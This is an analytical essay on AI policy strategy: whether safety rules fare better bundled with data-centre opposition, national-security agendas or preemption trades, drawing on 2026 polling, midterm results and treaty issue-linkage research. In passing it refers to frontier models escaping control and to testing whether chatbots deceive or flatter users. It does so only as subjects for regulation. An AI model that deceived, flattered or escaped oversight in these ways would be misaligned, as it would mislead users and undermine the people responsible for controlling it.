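| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 1,320 US adult citizens, 16 June–19 July 2026 | Whether they oppose or support new data centres in their area, or neither | 61% |
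| POLITICO | Americans, October 2026 | A data centre within three miles of home | 50% |
| NBC News exit poll, in Lundry | Midterm voters, November 2026 | A data centre in their community | 76% |

These figures don't form a trend, because the questions differ. A quarter of Annenberg's respondents chose the neutral answer, for example. Repeated questions are a better guide, and they show opposition rising steeply, from 49% in the spring in Annenberg's survey and from 28% in January in POLITICO's. In a Stockton University poll, New Jersey voters split 40% to 40% on data centres nationally, but 65% opposed one in their own town.

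Voters had a chance to act on these views in November. Lundry tracked 47 local ballot measures in ten states, and the side that wanted to restrict data centres won 46 of them. In Wilmington, Ohio, about 80% voted to overturn the rezoning of roughly 546 acres, although the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed months earlier.

The effect of data centres on votes for candidates is harder to determine. In NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but about 90% said the same of corruption and of the cost of living. TrueDot tested the effect of question wording in a survey of 1,952 registered voters, which OpenAI paid for. It asked half the sample how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote, and 57% answered "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced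 their vote at all, and only 33% said yes. Across the whole sample, 3% named data centres as their most important issue.

Election results alone can't settle this. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that Democrats who took hard lines on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia. Of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time Newsweek published *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026), 13 had records that favoured faster AI adoption. But Republicans did badly in general, and most of them already leaned in favour of data centres.

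### Objections to the coalition

Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, disputes the first premise. He told Transformer that the safety community's best assets are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run popular movement could ruin both. In Annenberg's survey, 68% of respondents said the government had done too little to regulate AI, including 58% of Republicans. McCoy replies that Congress will act on AI regardless, and that the organised groups that take part will shape the result. McCoy probably has the better argument on this point, because legislators can easily ignore a majority that never contacts them.

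The polling on data centres is strong, but it may reflect worry about bills and water more than worry about AI. In an April survey, Gallup asked opponents to give their reasons in their own words. Half mentioned resource use, about a fifth mentioned local quality of life, and a similar share mentioned economic costs such as higher utility bills. Most of the remaining reasons were concerns about AI itself. Supporters of the coalition respond that people oppose data centres because they have no other way to influence AI. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) calls the sites a "proxy" for citizens' feedback on AI.

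Annenberg's results are hard to reconcile with the proxy theory. If people opposed data centres mainly as a stand-in for AI, one would expect their views on the two to move together. But opposition to local data centres rose by 12 points in four months, while views of AI's effect on the country and demand for regulation stayed the same. Among heavy users of AI, 29% expected it to affect the country negatively, against 54% of people who never used it, yet the two groups opposed local data centres at similar rates (60% and 64%).

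Schneier and Sanders doubt how much leverage the sites provide. They argue that local campaigns do best against early, speculative projects that might never have gone ahead, and that well-funded developers can outlast a town. Officials in Saline Township, Michigan, which has 3,000 people, rejected a site backed by OpenAI and Oracle, but the developers sued and won a settlement that let them build. Companies can also move. Holly Buck, a professor of environment and sustainability, argued in Jacobin that a moratorium would send the burdens to places with weaker rules. That objection is more serious for frontier safety, because a dangerous model is just as dangerous wherever it is trained.

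AI Now Institute's *The Need for Transformative, North Star Policy* accepts part of this and calls for wider protections so that one community's restrictions do not push a project onto its neighbours. Supporters can also point to the scale of the disruption. Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition, counted 75 projects worth $130 billion that opponents blocked or delayed in the first three months of 2026, according to Brookings. Such delays matter to companies racing one another, even if they eventually build somewhere else.

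The fourth premise looks weakest. Local residents have most of the leverage here because they can call off the opposition, and those who fear higher power bills can settle for lower ones. In October President Trump urged developers to pay communities a "dividend", and wrote that unpopular data centres had become "extremely popular" once the parties struck a financial deal. If he is even partly right, companies can buy consent with cash or cheap electricity without conceding anything on AI. Local opposition also need not mean support for federal AI rules. Rasmussen Reports' *Data Centers*, a July 2026 poll, found that most voters didn't want a data centre nearby but didn't want Congress involved either.

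The coalition's own organisers might make the same trade. The *North Star Data Center Policy Toolkit* (Brennan and Finn, 2025) puts protection from AI harms last in its list of demands, after proposals on the grid, fossil fuels, nuclear rules and the economy. Leicht warns of an "omnicause", a movement that takes up everyone's grievances and lets existential risk drop out of the final law. AI Now makes the opposite complaint, that existential risk recently drew attention away from existing harms and from enforcing existing laws. Each side thinks the other's priorities crowd out its own, which suggests that they would compete for space in a bill.

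Transformer replies to Leicht that existential risk already ranks last among the public's concerns and may need a coalition to get onto the agenda at all. That is a good reason to try, provided the attempt has no downside. Some frontier-safety advocates would go further and add a clause on untested AI models to a county's data-centre ban. They expect to lose in court but hope to make people ask what an untested model is. This would be a pure form of tactical linkage, aimed more at publicity than at a rule that survives.

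Party politics could also break up the coalition. Teirstein and Yoder, in *America's data center backlash is bipartisan*, compare the coalition with the early campaign against fracking. Republicans were among the opponents in New York before the state banned fracking in 2014, but the issue then became partisan, and only five states have bans today. Organisers reply that data centres are new enough for people to form alliances that are no longer possible in older energy disputes. Most voters in both parties still oppose local sites, but Long and Blaeser (2026), in *Democrats drive voter opposition to data centers, POLITICO Poll finds*, reported in July that attitudes had become more polarised over six months.

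Newsweek scored members of Congress from 1 (AI sceptic) to 5 (AI booster). Republicans averaged 3.64 on data centres and Democrats 1.97, but the parties were close on safety, regulation, jobs and national security. Joining a safety rule to a data-centre bill would therefore tie an issue on which the parties nearly agree to one that divides them. The rule might gain public attention but lose Republican votes.

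### Safety as part of national strategy

A government that sees AI as a source of wealth or military strength already has the money, staff and votes that a popular movement has to gather. Advocates of joining safety rules to a wider agenda want such a government to make safety one of its goals.

The European argument is that common safety rules increase trust and lower costs. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, told the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that having one set of safety rules for the whole EU, instead of 27 national ones, is in the interest of business. Customers are more willing to buy a product they trust, and a small firm can sell across the EU after learning one law. On this view, simplifying the rules protects them, because companies will resent and evade duties that overlap or that start before the technical standards are written. The EU's digital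 simplification package is based on this reasoning.

In the United States, the argument is that tying safety rules to national security can speed up the use of AI and help the rules last. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said in an October 2024 speech that agencies are slower to use AI systems whose safety and reliability they doubt, so testing helps the country keep ahead of China. The title of the national security memorandum Biden issued that day combines American leadership in AI, national security and the "Safety, Security, and Trustworthiness" of the technology. Both parties also care about defence and competition with China, so a safety measure that serves those aims should still have supporters after public alarm about AI has faded.

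China's leaders describe security and development as parts of one task. Xi Jinping said in 2016 that security is the precondition for development and that development guarantees security. The 2023 measures on generative AI commit the state to giving the two equal weight. "Security" here is broader than "safety" in Western debates and includes political stability and control of information.

These arguments share three premises. The first is that safer AI spreads faster or works better, so that safety contributes to growth or power. The second is that the growth and security agendas will outlast public concern about AI. The third is that the officials in charge will be willing to keep a safety rule even when doing so has drawbacks for them.

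Whether safety contributes to growth depends on the kind of safety. A hospital benefits from a reliable diagnostic system and will pay for reliability. But if someone uses a frontier model to build a weapon, most of the victims will have bought nothing from the model's developer, so customers have little reason to demand precautions. People who defend safety rules on security grounds can reply that a government cares about such losses even when customers do not. That argument applies to theft of models, sabotage and weapons, but much less well to discrimination in hiring or lending, because an unfair system can still be secure.

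Belonging to these durable agendas has not always protected the rules. A 2025 account by the AI Now Institute, a critic of this approach, describes how quickly support for regulation disappeared. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Congress in 2023 that regulation was "essential", and fifteen months later his company was lobbying against what AI Now calls a minor safety provision. Trump then cancelled Biden's order on AI safety, and the European Commission withdrew a proposed directive on liability for harm caused by AI.

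Advocates of the security route can answer that most of these were stand-alone measures or executive orders, while AI provisions have kept passing in the yearly defence act. Strategic value can also protect European rules, at least until the EU trades them away. AI Now notes that the rules gave the EU a rare source of leverage in its trade dispute with the United States, which complicated the effort to loosen them.

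Officials' willingness to make sacrifices is harder to defend. According to AI Now, a proposal for public AI computing survived under Biden's memorandum, but its purpose changed from countering the concentration of resources in a few companies to promoting national competitiveness. Companies can use the same language against regulators, and AI Now expected Google to argue that breaking it up would harm national security.

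### When a rule slows growth

Some people who want safety to be part of a growth strategy also think a safety rule should give way if it slows growth. California's 2024 bill SB 1047 would have imposed documentation and review requirements on the largest AI companies for a narrow class of advanced models. Eight Democratic members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom, saying they feared the bill's effect on "the innovation economy of California", and he vetoed it. In January 2025, Trump issued an order to revoke federal policies that act as "barriers to American AI innovation".

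One argument for this position is based on safety. If a rule slows careful developers and lets a less careful rival take the lead, the world may end up with more dangerous AI. Growth also pays for research, inspectors and secure data centres. On this view, a legislator who cares about safety should weigh the harm from delay against the harm the rule prevents.

Almost any serious precaution takes time, so people who oppose precautions because of rivals need to say how much delay is too much, and they seldom give a figure. The rival can also reason this way. If the United States and China each drop a precaution because the other might, both lose its protection and neither gains a lead. A government could accept the concern about rivals and still keep a rule that delays a release by a week. The stronger claim would remove even that rule unless its benefits made up for the delay.

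### Which clauses should survive

We would expect different clauses in the final law under each approach. The predictions below follow from the arguments above. In them, "growth or security strategy" means the moderate version, which accepts some cost.

| Clause | With a popular coalition | With a growth or security strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on data centres' power and water use | Kept while local opposition lasts | Narrowed or removed |
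| Ban on sexual deepfakes | Kept | Kept |
| Protection of AI models from theft | Seldom a priority | Kept |
| Outside testing before a model's release | Kept if sponsors connect it to a harm that voters recognise | Kept for government purchases, otherwise postponed or made voluntary |
| Preemption of state AI laws | Removed | Added, at least in the United States |

Outside testing is the most informative row, since it takes up developers' time and few voters know what it involves. The November ballot results are discouraging for a coalition that wants it. The restricting side averaged 81% when the question was whether people wanted data centres, but only 51% on five measures that set up a procedure, such as zoning or a public vote on large developments. Without one of the five, a vote by 430 people in Harwood, North Dakota, the second average rises to 57%. This is a small sample of local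 land-use rules, but testing, auditing and incident reporting are also procedures, so a movement that is very good at blocking data centres may have much more trouble winning votes for safety procedures.

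## The case for negotiating safety rules separately

Leicht's complaint about the "omnicause" is part of a longer argument. In *A Preemption Deal Worth Making* (October 2025), Leicht advised frontier-safety advocates to stop adding clauses to other people's bills and make one explicit trade. They would accept federal preemption of some state AI laws, and in return Congress would pass a narrow but demanding law on frontier safety. They would make this trade with the "accelerationists", who want faster AI development with fewer rules and had tried that summer to get preemption without offering anything in return.

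### Why allies might give up a frontier clause

As AI entered people's lives in 2025, Leicht saw voters worrying about jobs and child safety, but not about anything close to frontier risk. He expected politicians to focus on the same issues. A legislator can respond to parents' fears by requiring age checks on chatbots, and that law may be popular without requiring anyone to test a frontier model.

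Leicht seems to have been wrong that frontier risk would stay obscure. In September 2026, LaCasse reported that concern about developers losing control of frontier models had grown after several high-profile cyber incidents (*Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were working on a bipartisan safety bill. But Congress had no consensus and the president still opposed regulation, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), and Everett and Gold found the window for action before the midterms "essentially shut" (*Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, 2026). Leicht could still be right that public concern isn't enough to pass a frontier law.

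Leicht expects safety advocates' allies to be reliable in blocking laws but not in passing new ones. Unions, child-safety groups and frontier-safety groups could all oppose a ten-year ban on state AI laws, because each had state laws it wanted to keep, and the Senate removed that ban from the 2025 budget bill by 99 votes to 1. But a union has little reason to use its influence to help pass a new law on model testing when a simpler bill about layoffs would please its members.

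The Democrats who won Congress in November look divided in this way. A party insider called them "various tribes warring in the dark". *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) describes three groups: a left wing that wants moratoria on data centres and protections for workers, a group that would start with disclosure rules most people accept, and a group that backs the safety lobby's demands, such as independent audits.

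Leicht then considers a frontier clause in a "Christmas tree bill", a large bill to which many legislators have added provisions. A campaign network like Leading the Future may be unable to defeat a popular child-safety bill, but it can push to remove a clause that few voters have heard of. The other sponsors must then decide whether to risk a bill they have nearly passed to keep that clause, and Leicht sees little reason to think they would. He also fears that allies will stop inviting safety groups once they notice that industry lobbyists turn up whenever those groups are involved.

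The White House's March 2026 framework for federal AI legislation offers some support for negotiating safety rules separately. Transformer's *The White House is trying to make AI a partisan issue again* reports that the framework combined preemption with child safety and data centres but left out biological risk and loss of control. An AI package can therefore be built from popular issues without a clause on frontier AI. But the White House wrote this one, apparently to divide the coalition, so it is weak evidence about whether allies would have defended such a clause.

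The last premise explains why accelerationists would agree to a trade. Leicht's *The Devil You Know* describes their faction in the Trump administration, the "tech right", as having ample money and expertise but few voters. The faction gets its way on subjects the public ignores, and the public was starting to pay attention to AI. As AI becomes a mainstream issue, safety advocates gain influence relative to accelerationists, but both lose influence to populists, who in Leicht's view understand the technology poorly. Leicht's *The Night Before Preemption* added that safety advocates could block preemption by stalling until time ran out, but could not pass anything that way.

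### Ball's proposal and Leicht's higher price

Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, proposed a version of this trade about a week before Leicht did. He explains the idea in *Be It Enacted*, an essay in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, and provides a draft statute in *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025).

The safety half consists of publication requirements. A developer that had spent at least $1 billion on frontier AI research over three years would have to publish a safety and security framework. It would state which capabilities the developer considers dangerous, how it tests for them, what it does when a model has them, and when it would stop training or deployment. It would cover risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 100 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage, through a weapon of mass destruction,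 a cyberattack, or a model that commits what would be a serious crime or escapes control. Developers with at least 25 million monthly US users, and those making chatbots for children, would also have to publish a specification of how their models should behave.

In exchange, states could not impose new duties on AI developers for three years in the areas of algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, disclosure and mental health. They could still regulate how a hospital or an employer uses AI, and general laws on consumer protection and civil rights would still apply.

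The timing in Ball's draft favours the safety side. Preemption would start at once and the first frameworks would follow within 180 days, but preemption would expire after three years while the publication duties stayed. Industry would then have to ask Congress for an extension. In the earlier example of audits and permits, industry got its permits and could then push to repeal the audits.

The duties are light, since developers would choose their own danger thresholds and would not need outside approval for them. Ball intends this because he thinks rules that tell developers how to reduce frontier risks would probably cause more problems than they solve.

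Leicht thought the offer was too small. The framework duty closely follows SB 53, a California law that already made large frontier developers disclose their safety practices, and he did not see much risk that Congress would override that law. Suppose SB 53 and a federal copy are each worth 2 to safety advocates, and the deal's damage to their alliances subtracts 1. Accepting the deal leaves them with 1. If *x* is the chance that Congress overrides SB 53 without the deal, refusing is worth 2(1 − *x*), so they should accept only if *x* is above one half.

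Leicht therefore asked for fairly hands-off testing before deployment, or minimal "entity-based" regulation, which applies to a whole company instead of each model. He wanted the safety half of the deal to be strong but narrower than the preemption. He also told safety advocates not to add rules on current harms to please their allies, since every addition would make the deal less attractive to accelerationists. He and Ball disagree about more than how much to concede, though, since Ball would probably regard a testing mandate as bad policy even if it won the votes.

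### A trade within AI policy

Exchanging preemption for safety rules is still issue linkage. Its supporters think it differs from a Christmas tree bill because both halves concern who makes the rules for AI developers and what those rules say. If Congress sets a national standard, it also has to decide what happens to the state standards. Foundation for American Innovation's *The White House AI Framework Represents Real Progress* (2026) describes a consensus that there should be no federal preemption without a national framework. Some opponents of preemption accept the connection too. In an article on the website of the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, Carson of Public First Action, a group that has fought preemption, calls preemption "a natural part of our constitutional order" once there is a comprehensive federal approach.

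Bargaining power also differs. The sponsors of a child-safety bill can drop a frontier clause and keep their majority. In a two-part deal, the safety side consents in exchange for the frontier law, so accelerationists cannot expect its consent if they drop that law. As in the three-bloc example, this protection ends if the accelerationists find another partner, perhaps by pairing preemption with child safety.

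Ball's list of four areas also makes the link look less substantive. A framework for catastrophic risk overlaps with state disclosure laws but has no obvious connection to algorithmic pricing or mental health. For those areas the linkage is tactical, and safety advocates would be giving up rules that other groups want.

Leicht (2026) later moved some way towards bundling. In *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, published in January, he advised safety advocates to connect specific frontier measures to specific public worries. A child-safety law, for example, could require tests of whether a chatbot deceives or flatters its users, where other bills would only check users' ages. Deception and flattery also matter in much more capable models, so the same clause would serve both purposes, and nobody could remove the frontier part without badly weakening the child-safety part. He still recommended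 the preemption trade to accelerationists, and still expected negotiators to throw out any frontier policy merely added to a popular bill.

### The polarisation objection

A bundle can also damage safety bills that were never part of it. Some safety advocates raised this worry in March 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders announced legislation for a moratorium on new data centres. They expected it to do little for safety, because existing data centres would keep running and companies would put more money into research using the computers they already had. They also expected most people to see it as a complaint about water and electricity, even though Sanders spoke about existential risk. Opponents could then present all AI regulation as left-wing environmentalism disguised as safety, and later proposals, such as international monitoring of computing power, would get the same label.

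Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy*, which criticises the Sanders bill, counts moratorium proposals in at least 12 state legislatures. It calls Sanders one of the few sponsors to justify a moratorium on safety grounds. That supports the worry, because one senator's reasons are unlikely to change what the public thinks a moratorium is for. The predicted attack also appeared in June 2026, when the partisan newsletter Dossier's *'Safe and Effective'* portrayed the moratorium campaign as a front for donors linked to effective altruism, a movement with close ties to AI safety. One newsletter doesn't show that many people believe this.

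The evidence on voters gives the objection less support. Spotlight PA (2026) cites survey data in which 53% of conservative Republicans opposed a data centre in their area, compared with 44% of moderate Republicans. Axios' *The new existential threat to AI* (2026) reports that Tom Tiffany, the Republican candidate for governor of Wisconsin and a Trump ally, ran advertisements attacking his Democratic opponent for suggesting that the state could become an AI data hub. Voters may therefore not associate a local data-centre rule with either party if Republicans sponsor it. The objection is stronger against a national moratorium sponsored by one of the country's best-known socialists.

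Andy Masley, who writes about misconceptions regarding AI's environmental impact and also worries about advanced AI, fears that voters will come to see a ban on data centres as the toughest possible position on AI. A politician who backed one would get credit for doing something, and the next person to propose rules for frontier models would be asking for a second AI bill. This concern would apply even if both parties supported moratoria.

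Masley also cites an estimate by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan that a one-year ban on data centres in one state would delay AI progress by about 5 to 10 hours, even if nobody built the blocked centres elsewhere. Frontier training takes place at perhaps a dozen sites, and Masley knows of no successful campaign against any of them. If that is right, a moratorium mostly makes AI slower and more expensive for the public, while companies keep training the models he worries about. He says he is unsure, but rates the backlash as neutral to somewhat negative for safety.

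A safety group that negotiated Leicht's trade with accelerationists could also expect a hostile label from its former allies. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a think tank that works on frontier risk, called preemption without meaningful guardrails a "handout to Big Tech" at the expense of children, communities and jobs.

### What the trade would cost

State laws already exist, while the value of a federal duty depends entirely on how federal officials implement it. Ball's draft relies on the Federal Trade Commission, which could write detailed rules but would not have to. In *The Federal AI Policy Framework*, the blogger Zvi made a stronger version of this complaint about the White House framework, saying it would override state laws in the most important places and replace them with "essentially nothing".

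In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan offered better terms in a draft called the Great American AI Act. It paired a three-year freeze on state laws with mandatory transparency and third-party audits, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*. The audits go beyond anything in Ball's statute, but safety groups still objected. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told ArcaMax that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". ARI, another advocacy group, ran advertisements urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI legislation.

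Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, a commentary for the legal institute LawAI, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI so far but judged it harmful on balance because it would override so many state laws. He thought a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step. This suggests he objected to the draft's terms rather than to the principle of accepting some preemption in exchange for federal powers.

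The harm to alliances is harder to estimate. Leicht concedes that showing willingness to negotiate would hurt safety advocates even if the deal then collapsed. He proposes that groups with fewer commitments to the coalition hold the talks in secret, while others voice mild reservations in public and let congressional offices know that they will not fight the bill. This might work once, but a child-safety group that learned of it afterwards would have good reason never to trust those partners again.

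The three-year limit makes this worse because industry would probably ask Congress to extend the preemption, and safety advocates would then need the same unions and parents' groups that helped defeat the 2025 ban. Leicht replies that a united coalition has not won any frontier rules. That was a fair point in 2025, but nobody has yet passed the alternative deal either.

Supporters of a narrow bill may also find no must-pass bill to attach it to. By January 2026 an attempt to put preemption into the defence act had failed, and Leicht saw no similar bill left. A stand-alone bill normally needs 60 votes in the Senate, and LawAI thought the most likely result of the preemption debate was that nothing would pass. The larger Democratic majorities make 60 votes easier to find, but Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach to AI Policy* that a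 president who prefers light regulation could still veto the bill.

Leicht forecast deadlock before the November 2026 midterms and election results too noisy to settle much about AI. Both forecasts held up fairly well, since Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judged that AI had decided few votes outside local contests. Leicht did worse on money and timing. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, counts $44.4 million spent by safety and populist campaign groups against $27.9 million by the tech right, and Hashim now expects a stronger frontier law with narrower preemption than Obernolte and Trahan offered. If such a law passes, the advocates who refused a deal in 2025 will have gained by waiting.

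### The cruxes

Four questions divide people who would negotiate safety rules separately from those who would bundle them.

1. Do packages add votes? If a safety rule could pass alone, a package only gives more people a chance to bargain it away. The 2026 midterms may have given some frontier rules a majority of their own, in which case advice that was sound in 2025 could be wrong in 2027.

2. Who can strip a clause, and what does it cost them? Leicht imagines a lobbyist and one wavering legislator late in the negotiations, with allies who look away. Supporters of a popular coalition expect those allies to object. A drafting history can show who asked for a deletion and whether anyone made them pay for it.

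3. Which agenda protects which rules? Leicht doubts that campaigns about jobs or children will protect a frontier rule unless it also does something for workers or children. People who favour the security route think defence officials will protect rules against model theft and sabotage. Both could be right, and then the choice of companion would matter more than the choice between bundling and separation.

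4. Do bundled rules last? A rule that passed because of a temporary alliance may lose its defenders when the alliance ends. But a stand-alone law can lose them too, as Colorado's did before it ever took effect. Bundling would have to make rules measurably shorter-lived than similar rules that passed alone, and a fair comparison needs several years of history, which most AI laws do not yet have.

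## Whether linked clauses worked in earlier agreements

Researchers have studied linked clauses in older treaties on military alliances, farm trade, human rights and forest protection, and one study covers more than a century. These researchers mostly ask whether adding a second issue helped governments reach an agreement, or whether a linked clause changed what governments did afterwards.

### Reaching agreement

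Measuring whether linkage helps negotiators requires data on talks that failed as well as talks that produced a treaty. In *Does Issue Linkage Work?*, Poast (2012) combined a database of military alliances with new data on failed alliance talks. Poast (2013) reports in *Issue linkage and international cooperation* that the full set covers 308 negotiations involving European states between 1815 and 1945, of which 127 failed. Governments can easily negotiate an alliance and a trade concession separately, so a trade offer made during alliance talks is a fairly clear case of linkage. Poast matched talks that included such an offer with talks that were similar in other ways, such as the number of states and the size of their armies. From 1860 to 1945, a trade offer raised the chance of agreement by 36 percentage points.

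That estimate rests on very few offers. Diplomats offered trade or aid in only 20 of the 308 negotiations, and trade in just 12. Historians may also have overlooked offers in talks that came to nothing, which would make linkage look more successful than it was. After allowing for missing offers, Poast put the largest possible effect at 23 points. Matching also cannot correct for unrecorded differences. For example, a government may have offered trade mainly when it already thought a deal was close.

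Trade offers did not help before 1860. Negotiations that included them were 51 percentage points less likely to end in agreement, although Poast warns that this figure comes from a very small sample. This is probably because European governments did not yet value trade agreements much. Britain and France did not sign the first major free-trade treaty between European powers until 1860.

Farmers in Japan and Europe have long been organised enough to block imports. Davis (2004), in *International Institutions and Issue Linkage*, found that Japan and Europe were more likely to accept American demands to open their farm markets when an institution tied talks on agriculture to talks on industrial goods. Manufacturers who wanted to sell abroad then had a reason to lobby against the farmers at home.

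An earlier version, Davis (2001), *Linkage and Legalism in Institutions*, covers 267 cases between 1970 and 1999, each concerning one farm product or group of products. Davis scored linkage from 0, for talks on agriculture alone, to 3, for the tightest packages, and sorted outcomes into no, minor or major liberalisation. The analysis also took account of American threats, budget pressure and domestic politics. Strong linkage made major liberalisation substantially more likely in both places. Other methods also worked. Japan ended its beef quota in 1988 during a legal dispute under world trade rules, while the later package deal only lowered its beef tariff.

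The linkage score is a weak point because it can't easily separate linkage from everything else that changed between the Tokyo Round of the 1970s and the Uruguay Round, the world trade talks of 1986 to 1994. Every product scored 2 in the Tokyo Round and 3 in the Uruguay Round. Schoppa adds in *Agricultural Trade*, a review of Davis's book on the subject, that governments fight over whether to link issues at all. Europe worked hard to keep farm trade separate from industrial tariffs in the Tokyo Round, and succeeded. The United States, with support from other farm exporters, insisted on a tighter package in the Uruguay Round, so American power may explain both the package and the concessions.

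A concession can also look larger than it is. Davis counts replacing a quota with a tariff as major liberalisation, but Schoppa notes that Japan eventually set its rice tariff at about 450%, high enough to deter most imports.

### Russia and the Kyoto Protocol

The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that limited industrialised countries' greenhouse gas emissions, is a well-known example of an apparent bargain. It could take effect only after countries that had produced 55% of the industrialised world's carbon dioxide in 1990 had ratified it. Once the United States withdrew in 2001, the treaty could not take effect without Russia, whose share was about 17%. Russia meanwhile wanted to join the World Trade Organization (WTO) and needed the EU's consent.

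Perez, in *Multiple Regimes, Issue Linkage, and International Cooperation*, finds it attractive to link trade benefits to emission cuts because the threat of losing those benefits can deter a country from leaving the cuts to others, as in Conconi and Perroni's model.

On 21 May 2004, the EU and Russia agreed terms for Russia's entry to the World Trade Organization. President Putin said the same day that the EU's flexibility would improve Russia's attitude to the Kyoto Protocol, and promised to speed up ratification. The Russian parliament approved the protocol that October, and it took effect in February 2005.

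The timing and Putin's remark are good evidence that the two decisions were connected, but they don't show that Russia would otherwise have refused. No published agreement made one depend on the other. Russia also made trade concessions to win the EU's consent, including a promise to raise gas prices for its own industry. Its Kyoto target was only to keep emissions at their 1990 level. Emissions had fallen by about a third since then as Soviet industry collapsed, so Russia could expect to have spare allowances to sell. Putin may have intended to ratify all along and delayed to get something in return. If there was a bargain, the EU obtained a ratification that the treaty badly needed, but Russia hardly had to change its behaviour.

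### What happened after signature

Governments that agree on a package still have to ratify it at home. *Post-Negotiation* (Spector, 1992) compared 33 environmental treaties open to countries everywhere. Countries took 4.75 years on average to ratify a treaty on one issue and 7.2 years to ratify one on several. The number of issues may not be the main cause, though. Treaties that combined disarmament with pollution control averaged 3 years, while those that combined conservation with regulations on industry averaged 10.1. Spector suspected that limits on industry drew business lobbyists into the debate. The study was a small pilot and included only treaties that eventually took effect, so it leaves out packages that failed completely.

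In *Trading Human Rights* (2005), Hafner-Burton compared trade agreements with "hard" and "soft" human rights standards. A hard standard makes trade benefits depend on how a government treats its citizens, while a soft standard mentions human rights without that condition. In data on 177 states from 1972 to 2002, hard standards were often associated with better human rights practices. Soft standards and ordinary human rights treaties did not systematically help. Hafner-Burton argues that persuading rulers to stop repression is slow and uncertain because they often gain power or wealth from it, but that a threat to withdraw trade benefits can work without changing their beliefs.

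Spilker and Böhmelt (2012), in *The impact of preferential trade agreements on governmental repression revisited*, dispute this. They argue that a government which expects to violate a hard clause will avoid signing one. Its trading partner also has reason to avoid the clause, because it would have to choose between punishing violations, which reduces its own trade, and ignoring them, which harms its reputation. When they collected new data running to 2009 and matched similar cases to correct for this selection, they found that hard clauses had no detectable effect.

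They illustrate the argument with two EU agreements. Chile, which was unlikely to violate human rights on a large scale, accepted a hard clause. Egypt's agreement, they report, did not mention human rights. Yet Hafner-Burton cites the EU's Euro-Mediterranean association agreements, which include Egypt's, as examples of hard standards, so part of the disagreement between the two studies may be about what the treaties contain. The selection problem is still serious, because some of the success that Hafner-Burton attributes to hard clauses is probably due to the kind of government that signs them. Neither study gives much reason to expect results from a soft clause.

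In *Can Issue Linkage Improve Treaty Credibility?*, Poast (2013) sought a harder test by studying the alliances of buffer states, which lie between two rivals and face a high risk of invasion. Buffer states whose alliances included trade provisions suffered fewer invasions than those without them, and their allies broke the terms less often. But a great power may have given trade terms to the buffer states it most intended to defend, so selection could explain some of this result as well.

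The most encouraging evidence comes from forest clauses in trade agreements. In *The Effectiveness of Environmental Provisions in Regional Trade Agreements* (2021), Ryan Abman, Clark Lundberg and Michele Ruta used satellite estimates to measure forest loss. They found that deforestation increased after agreements without forest protections took effect, but that specific clauses on forests or biodiversity offset the whole increase in similar agreements. The effect was concentrated in tropical developing countries with rich biodiversity. Governments that accept such clauses may already care more about forests. The researchers adjusted for this but could not assign clauses at random, so it may still explain part of the effect.

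Forest clauses have some advantages over human rights clauses. Trade raises the demand for farmland, so the agreement creates part of the harm that the clause is meant to prevent. Haas called this kind of connection substantive linkage. Forest clauses also name a particular harm that anyone with satellite images can check for, whereas a government can much more easily hide what happens in its prisons.

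### Packages and public support

Treaty studies reveal little about voters. Parrish Bergquist, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes ran a conjoint experiment for their 2020 paper, *Combining climate, economic, and social policy builds public support for climate action in the US*, asking 2,476 Americans to judge hypothetical climate packages whose contents varied at random. Support rose when a package also included affordable housing, a $15 minimum wage or a job guarantee.

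The researchers assigned the contents of each package at random, so this study avoids the selection problem in the treaty research. Its main weakness is that respondents judged imaginary packages, with no advertising against them, no amendments and no final bill.

The experiment also measured support for whole packages, so it can't settle Leicht's worry about allies. People who supported a package for its minimum wage might not mind if Congress removed the climate policy.

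### The Law of the Sea

Between 1973 and 1982, governments negotiated one treaty on navigation, fishing, coastal waters, pollution and the minerals of the deep seabed. In 1980, Haas called the package premature. He thought developing countries had assembled it as a bargaining strategy and that the issues had little in common except being "situated on or under the water".

The blog post *Issue linkage in the Law of the Sea* (2011) argues that Haas was wrong. Coastal states were claiming more and more of the sea next to them, and other states feared that any limited right would lead to ownership. A state with mining rights, for example, might send warships to protect them. On this account, governments had to settle the issues together because a concession on one could weaken their position on the rest.

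Governments adopted the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea in 1982 and allowed no reservations, so a country could not join while rejecting the part it disliked. The part on seabed mining deterred industrialised countries because it limited production, required mining companies to transfer technology, and set up an international enterprise to mine alongside them. The United States refused to sign, and Britain and West Germany also stayed out.

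In 1994 governments adopted a second agreement that rewrote the mining rules. It removed the production limits and compulsory technology transfer and gave industrialised countries more control over decisions. The convention took effect that November with its rules on navigation, fishing and coastal waters intact. Most industrialised countries then joined, although the United States never ratified it.

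This history supports Haas's argument about mining and the blog post's argument about the rest of the treaty. Developing countries had used the package to obtain mining rules that the countries with the capital and technology to mine did not accept. Those countries could stay outside the treaty and still sail through most of the waters it covered, so the threat of losing the whole package was weak. The parts nearly everyone needed survived the renegotiation.

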